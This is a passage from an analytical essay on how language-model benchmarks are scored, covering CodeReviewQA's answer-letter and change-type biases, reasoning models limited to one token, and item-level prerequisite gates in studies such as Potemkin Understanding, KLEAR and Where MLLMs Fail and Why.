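None of the 72 models did better than that. The highest score was 79.9%, from CodeGemma-1.1-7B, and 27 models scored between 75% and 80%. Lin and colleagues describe this as an ability small models already have, which stops improving with size. The same pattern would appear if many of the models simply tended to answer "modify".

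The scores for individual languages strengthen the suspicion. CodeGemma and Falcon-11B, from different developers, had identical scores in six of the nine languages and differed by one point in the other three. Both had a PPA above 99% but did badly on easy location, scoring 3.6% and 0.1%. We would expect this pattern if both models almost always chose "modify", but we can't confirm that they did because the published tables don't show accuracy for each change type.

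At least two models did recognise some deletions. The percentages in the solution tables imply that 77 of the 100 C# comments ask for something other than a deletion. Qwen2.5-72B got 82 of the C# change-type questions right and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B got 81, so they must have recognised at least five and four deletions respectively. Yet Qwen2.5-72B's overall score was 79.8%, almost the same as CodeGemma's, so we can't use the overall score to tell a model that recognises some deletions from one that may never choose that answer.

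The total can rank models in the wrong order. A model that recognised each of the three change types 70% of the time would score 70% overall, ten points less than one that always answered "modify". Llama-3.1-70B, the best model at revision, scored only 68.4% on change type, which Lin and colleagues call a regression. Its score rose to 74.1% with one worked example and 76.9% with two. The correct answer in both examples was "modify the code", so they may have taught the model to give the common answer more often.

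Averaging the separate accuracies on additions, deletions and modifications would fix this problem, because always answering "modify" would then score 33.3%. However, the accuracy on additions would have a wide margin of error, since there are only 35 of them.

A high PPA on change type is still useful as a format check. Llama-3.2-3B's 99.2% is good evidence that it can match short phrases to letters, however it chooses the phrase.

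A model may also be able to answer the solution questions without understanding the comment. In the example about Python versions, the correct revision assigns a new list with "=", while the wrong options use ">=", "<=" and "!=", which compare two values instead of setting one. A model could reject those options without reading the comment. In another example, the reviewer asks to change a name to "MediaDetails". All four options make that change, and the wrong ones differ only by replacing a function name that was already correct.

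Qwen2.5-72B's 97.1% on the easy solution questions therefore shows that it can recognise sound code and give the matching letter reliably. An evaluator could find out how much the comment contributed by asking the same questions without it. If the score stayed near 97%, the questions would be measuring knowledge of code.

### Why the location scores are so low

Most models with roughly 3 billion parameters or fewer scored between 0% and 3% on the easy location questions. Lin and colleagues conclude that finding the lines to change is the hardest part of understanding a review. But the low scores could also come from trouble using answer letters, strict scoring, or too little room to reason.

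Trouble matching answers to option letters is a plausible explanation for the results of models such as Falcon3-1B, whose PPA on location was close to 25%. But a model may also default to one letter because it does not know the answer, as on the Tajik questions described earlier.

A comparison within the Qwen2.5 family gives better evidence. Each size has a general version and a Coder version specialised for programming.

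| Size and version | Revision | PPA, hard location | Invariant accuracy, hard location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, general | 21.3% | 78.0% | 35.0% |
| 3B, Coder | 30.3% | 52.1% | 1.8% |
| 7B, general | 35.7% | 79.9% | 34.2% |
| 7B, Coder | 41.0% | 65.7% | 10.7% |
| 14B, general | 36.8% | 89.6% | 57.1% |
| 14B, Coder | 46.6% | 74.5% | 37.3% |
| 32B, general | 45.0% | 91.8% | 67.6% |
| 32B, Coder | 44.1% | 89.3% | 64.3% |

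At the three smaller sizes, the Coder version was better at revising code but much worse at the location questions. A model must change the right lines to reproduce the real revision, so the 3B Coder model changed the right lines for at least 30.3% of the comments. On the location questions, it gave the right letter in all 24 orders for only 1.8%. Memorised code might explain some of the successful revisions, but not why the general version did so much better on the location questions despite revising code less successfully.

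The Coder models' training probably affected how they handle these questions more than it affected their ability to find the right lines. The location format is demanding because a model has to find a line, read the number beside it, find that number among the options, and give the letter. A programmer revising code needs only the first of these steps.

Strict scoring also contributes, though the published figures do not show by how much. A model cannot pick the correct text more often than it picks its most frequent choice, so its average accuracy over the 24 orders cannot exceed its PPA. For Llama-3.2-3B on easy location, average accuracy could be anywhere from 0.8% to 47.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so we cannot tell whether the model was guessing or was right almost twice as often. Lin and colleagues could answer this from their existing data by publishing the average.

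For the largest models, real difficulty with location is the better explanation. Qwen2.5-72B scored 97.1% on the easy solution questions but 64.2% on the easy location questions. Both kinds of question have four lettered options and require a correct answer in all 24 orders of those options, so the letters and the strict scoring can't easily explain the 33-point gap. Some of the difficulty may still come from reading line numbers.

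Gemma 2 27B's score fell from 70.1% on the easy version of the location task to 58.7% on the hard version, although both used the same layout. This suggests that it could often identify roughly where the change belonged but not exactly which lines were involved. Similar options are also easier to confuse when a model has to match its answer to a letter, so the format may have caused part of the drop.

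### Reasoning models limited to one letter

Some of the 72 models were trained to reason at length before answering, which the one-token limit prevented. The three smallest DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, which learned from the outputs of the larger R1, scored 0.0%, 0.2% and 0.7% on easy location. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) studied the same three models on mathematics problems and found that most of their replies began with "Okay", "Alright", "First" or "To". If they also tend to start this way on questions about code, the software was comparing letters that the models were unlikely to produce at that point.

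*Do Stop Me Now* (2025), a study of what a reply's first token reveals, uses one way to reduce this mismatch. It inserts an empty thinking section before reading the first token's probabilities, so that a reasoning model is ready to begin its reply. Lin and colleagues do not describe any such step.

An empty thinking section would still leave the model no room to work out the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on a corrected version of MMLU. They interrupted its reasoning at different points and forced it to choose a letter. They also trained a classifier to predict its eventual answer from its internal activations.

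The classifier predicted the eventual answer much better than the forced letters did. Boppana and colleagues suggest that small models do poorly on forced answers because they don't normally produce text in which the reasoning ends so suddenly. But at the start of the reasoning, even the classifier's accuracy was close to chance. The model's answer was probably not determined yet, so a better way of reading the first letter would not have helped much.

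This model also has weaknesses that more room to write would not fix. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), a study of how models judge the similarity of words, it could write up to 2,000 tokens before choosing among three words. It still failed to make a valid choice 22% of the time, partly because it got stuck in loops. It was also built on a model specialised in mathematics, which may not have prepared it well for code reviews.

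Some reasoning models did better than guessing despite the one-letter limit. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 68.2% on easy location, close to the 70.9% of the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was further behind Llama-3.3-70B, with 55.0% against 74.4%. But when *AbstentionBench* (2025) let the distilled Llama model reason first, it was more accurate than Llama 3.3 70B on two sets of multiple-choice reasoning questions. Those questions were not about code, but the result makes it likely that CodeReviewQA underrated the distilled model.

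When Lin and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning on Llama-3.1-70B, its easy location score fell from 74.7% to 65.8%. However, Llama-3.1-70B is not a specialised reasoning model, and they did not repeat the test on any that are. Longer replies also give a model more chances to answer differently across the 24 orders.

### A control for the location questions

A short series of control questions could distinguish between most of these explanations. In one CodeReviewQA example, the comment requires changes to lines 5, 6 and 8. An evaluator could ask three questions of increasing difficulty using the same snippet and four options.

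| Question | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Which option lists lines 5, 6 and 8? | Match given numbers to a letter |
| Which option gives the numbers of these three lines? (The prompt quotes them.) | Also read the line numbers from the snippet |
| Which lines does the comment ask to modify? | Also work out what the comment requires |

The evaluator would run each question in all 24 orders and report both average accuracy and invariant accuracy. If Qwen2.5-Coder-3B failed to match the given numbers to a letter, we could not use its 1.8% on location to judge whether it understands comments. If it could match the numbers but could not find the line numbers of the quoted lines, the problem would be in reading the snippet. If it did well on both and still failed the original question, the most likely cause would be poor understanding of the comment.

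Reasoning models would need one more version, in which they can think first and then write the line numbers themselves. If DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B still chose the wrong lines, neither the letters nor the one-token limit could be the cause.

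## Checking prerequisites question by question

The control questions proposed for CodeReviewQA use the same code snippet as the question they accompany, so an evaluator can use them to filter individual answers as well as to compare averages. If a model cannot match lines 5, 6 and 8 to the right option letter on one snippet, the evaluator can leave out its answer about that snippet's review comment and keep its answers about the others. This item-level gate suits a model that has a skill only some of the time, because an entry requirement for the whole benchmark would either exclude all its answers or admit all of them.

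A gate can check knowledge as well as format. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Korean exam question about how to protect a large sum of money in the bank. The answer is to split it among several institutions, because the state guarantees deposits up to a limit at each one. A model may get this wrong because it doesn't know the rule or because it doesn't see how the rule applies.

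An evaluator could ask about the rule first and score the savings question only if the model knows the rule. If the model answers the savings question correctly, the evaluator could change the details and see whether the model still gets it right. Or the evaluator could state the rule in the prompt, so that a wrong answer must have a cause other than not knowing the rule.

### Lucky guesses

A model can pass a multiple-choice gate question by guessing. Suppose it knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option gate questions. It passes those 60 and guesses correctly on about 10 of the other 40, so about one in seven of its 70 passes is a lucky guess. The share is larger for models that know less. Asking each question twice with the options reordered, and requiring both answers to be correct, removes most of the lucky guesses if the model guesses independently each time.

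| Gate questions the model knows | Passes due to luck, asked once | Passes due to luck, asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 2% |
| 60% | 14% | 4% |
| 40% | 27% | 9% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |

These guesses make a model look worse at using what it knows. Suppose the model with 60 known answers applies its knowledge correctly 90% of the time, and the second question also has four options. It gets 54 of those 60 right, plus 2 or 3 of the 10 where it guessed the prerequisite correctly and has to guess again, for a score of about 81% on the 70 questions. The evaluator would conclude that the model misapplies its knowledge 19% of the time, almost twice the true rate of 10%.

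### Defining a concept and using it

A model is unlikely to write a correct definition by luck. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) first asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. They accepted 94.2% of the 224 definitions, then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined.

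| Task | Published failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example that meets certain constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The rate in the first row is twice the share of wrong answers, so a model guessing between yes and no would score 1.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then produced words that did not rhyme. When asked whether they rhymed, it correctly answered no. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

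They explain it using a keystone, a set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. An interpretation marks every possible definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if f* is the only interpretation a person might hold that agrees with f* on S, and no smaller set would do. Exams work for people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. If models can misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can agree with f* on S and still be wrong elsewhere.

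*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study has no human baseline. The missing baseline is a serious gap because Mancoridis and colleagues claim that no human would answer as the models did. They give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but no human scores. The post also criticises the doubling of the rates. That criticism is fair for the first task, but the post halves all three rates when only the first had been doubled.

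The gate also covers only one prerequisite. A model has to know how words sound to write a slant rhyme, and defining the term does not test that. Some of the failures may come from other missing knowledge. Others may reflect debatable labels, since the psychology examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter gate, which required a correct definition and correct answers to some yes-or-no questions about examples. They then checked whether the model got all ten of a further set of these questions right, and found only modest improvement. But a model can guess each yes-or-no question correctly half the time, so a few of them add little to the gate. Ten correct answers out of ten is also a high standard, since a model that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it for only 35%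 of concepts.

The seven models date from 2025 or earlier, but the question is still current. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares the pattern to a "knowing-doing gap", and *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) also distinguishes stating an abstract rule from applying it to new values.

### Answering the original question and then a variant

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, used existing benchmark questions as prerequisite checks for ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In each test, a model produces something with a stated property and then has to recognise or act on that property. For example, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes correct, then tries to answer the new version. In other tests, it judges its own examples or deliberately flawed reasoning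 it has written.

Four gates decide which results count.

| Reason for exclusion | Example | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| The model names no single concept behind the question | Which tribe did Crazy Horse lead? | 15.25% |
| The model gets the original multiple-choice question wrong | A puzzle about who is lying | 13.00% |
| "None of the above" could not be correct | Which of three books is leftmost, with all three listed | 25.17% |
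| The model refuses to write what the test needs | A deliberately wrong explanation of exercise advice | 7.63% |

Each percentage refers only to the cases that reached that gate, and Mancoridis and Hitzig do not give the counts. If the first three gates apply one after another, about 55% of attempts at the "None of the above" test pass all three.

They corrected the remaining results for chance, so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. Models recognised their own valid examples of a concept well (0.89) but were less reliable on their own lists of examples (0.60). When models wrote a correct answer with incomplete reasoning, they recognised the gap slightly less often than chance (−0.08).

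GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on the "None of the above" test, which means it chose that option about 30% of the time. Guessing among five options would give 20%, and the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so the result is compatible with guessing. The model had already answered the original questions correctly, so it probably had the subject knowledge. But its mistake may have been in rewriting the question rather than in answering it. If one of the old options was still correct, the model was right to choose it.

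Format could also have caused some of the disagreements. GPT-5 Pro checked 200 outputs against their instructions and flagged 37 as malformed. Mancoridis and Hitzig read ten of the 37 and found nothing wrong with them. Because they read only ten, up to about a quarter of the flagged outputs could still be malformed, or roughly 5% of all 200.

Passing these tests is not evidence that a model is right. In a medical comparison of ten models, the more consistent ones repeated more mistakes from a set confirmed by doctors, even after adjustment for their scores on medical exam questions. This association appeared between models but not between concepts within one model. Because the sample was small, it may reflect other differences among the models.

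### Different questions for different models

Gates remove different questions for different models, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that gates can remove the harder ones. This can make a more knowledgeable model look worse. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, each with a variant. Two models are equally good at applying what they know, and get 90% of easy variants and 50% of hard variants right. Model A knows all the easy answers but only 10 of the hard ones, while Model B knows every answer.

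| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that pass the gate | 50 easy, 10 hard | 50 easy, 50 hard |
| Correct variants | 45 + 5 = 50 | 45 + 25 = 70 |
| Score among gated questions | 83% | 70% |
| Correct variants out of all 100 questions | 50% | 70% |

An evaluator could compare the models only on the 60 questions that both passed, where they would tie at 83%. With more models, few questions may be left. If ten models each passed a random 74% of questions, they would have only 5% of questions in common. The real overlap would be larger because models tend to find the same questions hard, but the shared questions would be mostly easy. It's therefore worth reporting how many questions each model passed and its score out of all questions alongside the gated score.

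The gate can also affect the answer that follows it. If a model has just written that the state guarantees deposits up to a limit at each bank, it is more likely to suggest splitting the money between banks. The evaluator would then be testing whether the model can use a rule after being reminded of it.

Separate conversations prevent this reminder, but a model that answers correctly in one may not in the next, as GPT-6 Luna's changing answers to repeated prompts showed. An evaluator can estimate the reminder's effect by asking half of the savings questions before the gate question and half after it.

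### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

When the prompt supplies the knowledge, every model can answer every question, so gates no longer select the questions. CodeReviewQA does something similar when it reveals the answer to one question in the next. Sinha and colleagues went further in their study of running totals. Their prompts supplied all the necessary knowledge and also named the words to add, so the model did not have to plan. It only had to look up each word's number and add it to the total, which Sinha and colleagues call execution.

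Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, got fewer than half of its runs entirely right by the fifteenth turn. If a model is right with probability p at each step, and its errors are independent, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. Its chance of success falls to one half after

t = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps, or about 69 steps for a model that is right 99% of the time. Qwen3-32B's result would require a constant accuracy of no more than about 95.5% per step. In fact, accuracy tended to fall as the task went on.

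To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. Models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start when every earlier answer had been corrected, so length itself seems to cause errors. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

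Earlier errors also matter for item-level gates, because a model that fails a gate question may be more likely to make a mistake on the next question if both are in the same conversation. The experiment also shows that a model can pass a check of a skill on the first step and fail at that skill later in the same task.

Supplied facts may repeat or contradict what a model remembers. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *STRESSEVAL* by inventing the facts. They separate failures where the model lacked a fact from failures where the source contained everything it needed. For the second group, they write a new source that poses the same difficulty but describes fictitious things. In one example, a model compared the prices of two plans without noticing that one was billed monthly and the other yearly. A table of invented plans can test for the same mistake, and remembering real prices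 doesn't help the model.

GPT-5.2 wrote the new questions, which were based on its own mistakes. The benchmark therefore concentrates on that model's weaknesses, which other models may not share.

### Sorting 5,808 wrong answers

Kim and colleagues combined labels for wrong answers with a test of supplied knowledge. They first used GPT-5.4 to sort 7,340 Korean multiple-choice questions by how much work it takes to apply the required knowledge.

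| Level | What the question requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Recall a fact | How many justices sit on the Constitutional Court? |
| A1 | Use a rule whose condition the question states | Who decides custody if divorcing parents cannot agree? |
| A2 | Work out whether a rule's condition holds | How can someone protect a large sum in the bank? |
| A3 | Choose between competing rules | Which of two systems of government fits a given political view? |

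Two people independently labelled 60 of the questions. GPT-5.4's labels for these levels agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.69, while the two people agreed with each other at 0.60.

Three Korean models, K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and Solar Open, together gave 5,808 wrong answers. GPT-5.4 compared the reasoning behind each one with a reference solution and assigned one or more of 13 error types. When it assigned several, Kim and colleagues counted the one it marked as most important.

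| Cause | Wrong answers | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge failure | 3,422 (58.9%) | Recalling a fact or figure wrongly (2,425) |
| Application failure | 1,736 (29.9%) | Stating the right rule but misjudging its scope, condition or exception (1,401) |
| Other | 650 (11.2%) | Faulty question (342), missing or invalid answer (262) |

Some application failures may be format failures. In 170 cases, the model judged every option correctly but overlooked a word such as "not" or "except" in the question. In three more, it judged each statement correctly but chose the wrong combination. Together with the missing and invalid answers, these make up 7.5% of all errors. Whether misreading "not" is a format failure depends on whether the exam is meant to test careful reading.

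The labels are less certain than the exact counts make them appear. GPT-5.4 also wrote the reference solutions, with access to the correct answers, and no expert verified those solutions. To check the labels, Kim and colleagues gave K-EXAONE and Solar Open the required knowledge on 702 of the questions and had the models try again.

| Original error | K-EXAONE corrected | Solar Open corrected |
|---|---|---|
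| Recalled a fact wrongly | 91.0% | 84.7% |
| Misjudged the scope or condition of a rule | 75.9% | 78.9% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but supplying knowledge also fixed most of the errors in the second row. Perhaps the models stated the rule correctly but recalled its conditions only vaguely, or the added text highlighted the relevant detail. Some answers would also have changed on a second attempt without any help. The division between knowledge and application is therefore much less clear than the labels make it look.

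Accuracy fell from 88.5% at A1 to 60.0% at A3, but the questions at the two levels also require different knowledge. Kim and colleagues therefore wrote 287 new versions of existing questions that require the same knowledge but make it harder to apply. For each original question, GPT-5.5 listed the facts and rules that the new versions could use. With the list, 1.9% of candidate questions needed outside knowledge, compared with 20.4% without it.

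Thirty of the original questions had A1, A2 and A3 versions. On these, the share of the Korean models' errors labelled as application failures was 37.3% at A1, 60.0% at A2 and 76.9% at A3. When the prompt supplied the knowledge, seven of the eight models tested scored between 83.3% and 100% on the full set of A2 questions, and all eight scored between 62.7% and 94.3% on A3. Adding an explanation of how the rules relate to each other raised A3 scores by a further 2.9 to 15.3 points. These scores are better evidence of trouble applying knowledge than the labels are, because the models still got questions wrong when the prompt supplied the knowledge.

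These questions were also selected for difficulty. At least two of the Korean models had got nearly all the originals wrong, and a new question was kept only if a small model, GPT-5-nano, got it wrong. The scores therefore probably make the Korean models look weaker than a random sample would. GPT-6.1 Sol's score did not decline without supplied knowledge (91.0% on A2 and 92.3% on A3), so not all current models have this difficulty.

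### Measuring how much one prerequisite matters

Supplying everything at once does not show which piece was missing. Testing the pieces separately may not show it either, because a model can fail a sub-question whose answer it never needed. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, make this point about multimodal models, which take images and video as well as text. They divided ten tasks into 46 smaller ones and mapped which depend on which. For each prerequisite, they gave the model the correct answer in the prompt, a wrong answer, or no answer.

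They define natural capability as accuracy with nothing supplied and intrinsic capability as accuracy with all the prerequisites correct. The table gives averages for twelve models.

| Type of task | Natural capability | Intrinsic capability |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 |

The models seemed worst at cognitive tasks, but more than half of their errors on those tasks disappeared once they had the right prerequisites. Most of their spatial and temporal errors remained.

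Two further scores measure the effect of one prerequisite. The S-score concerns sufficiency, or how many failures it can rescue alone:

S = (accuracy with only this prerequisite supplied − accuracy with none) / (1 − accuracy with none)

The N-score concerns necessity, or how many successes depend on it when the others are in place:

N = (accuracy with all supplied − accuracy with all but this one) / accuracy with all supplied

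Negative values count as zero. In one task, supplying one prerequisite raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, so S = 0.38 / 0.73 = 0.52.

This is a lower bound on the probability of sufficiency. Of 100 attempts, 27 succeed without help and 65 with it. If the help never turns a success into a failure, it fixes 38 of the 73 failures, or 52%. If it does turn some successes into failures, it must fix more than 38 to reach 65 successes. At most, it could turn all 27 successes into failures and fix 65 of the 73 failures, or 89%. The true probability therefore lies between 52% and 89%. The N-score is a lower bound on the probability of necessity for the same reason.

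To interpret the scores this way, Hu and colleagues must assume that a model given the correct answer to a prerequisite in its prompt behaves like one that has worked out the answer itself. They call this assumption exogeneity, and justify it by arguing that no one can reliably observe whether a model got a prerequisite right while solving the whole task. The assumption could fail if a model ignores the supplied answer, or if it learns other useful things when it works out the answer itself.

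Supplying only the most helpful prerequisite achieved 84% of the gain from supplying them all. The most helpful prerequisite was rarely the one the models were worst at. On tasks with many prerequisites, supplying the most helpful one achieved 76% of the full gain, while supplying the one with the lowest accuracy achieved only 36%. A developer who trained a model on its weakest sub-task could easily miss the sub-task where improvement would help more.

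On cognitive tasks, ten of the twelve models did better with wrong answers to the prerequisite questions than with no prerequisites at all, even though Hu and colleagues had picked the wrong answers at random. The list of sub-questions may have shown the models how to approach the task. If so, some of the gain from correct answers also comes from that list and is not evidence that the models lacked the answers.

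Comparing correct answers with wrong ones would remove this effect if the prompts were otherwise alike. But Hu and colleagues often accompanied correct answers with boxes or paths drawn on the image, and gave wrong answers only as text. Repeating the test with correct answers as text alone would show how much the drawings contributed.
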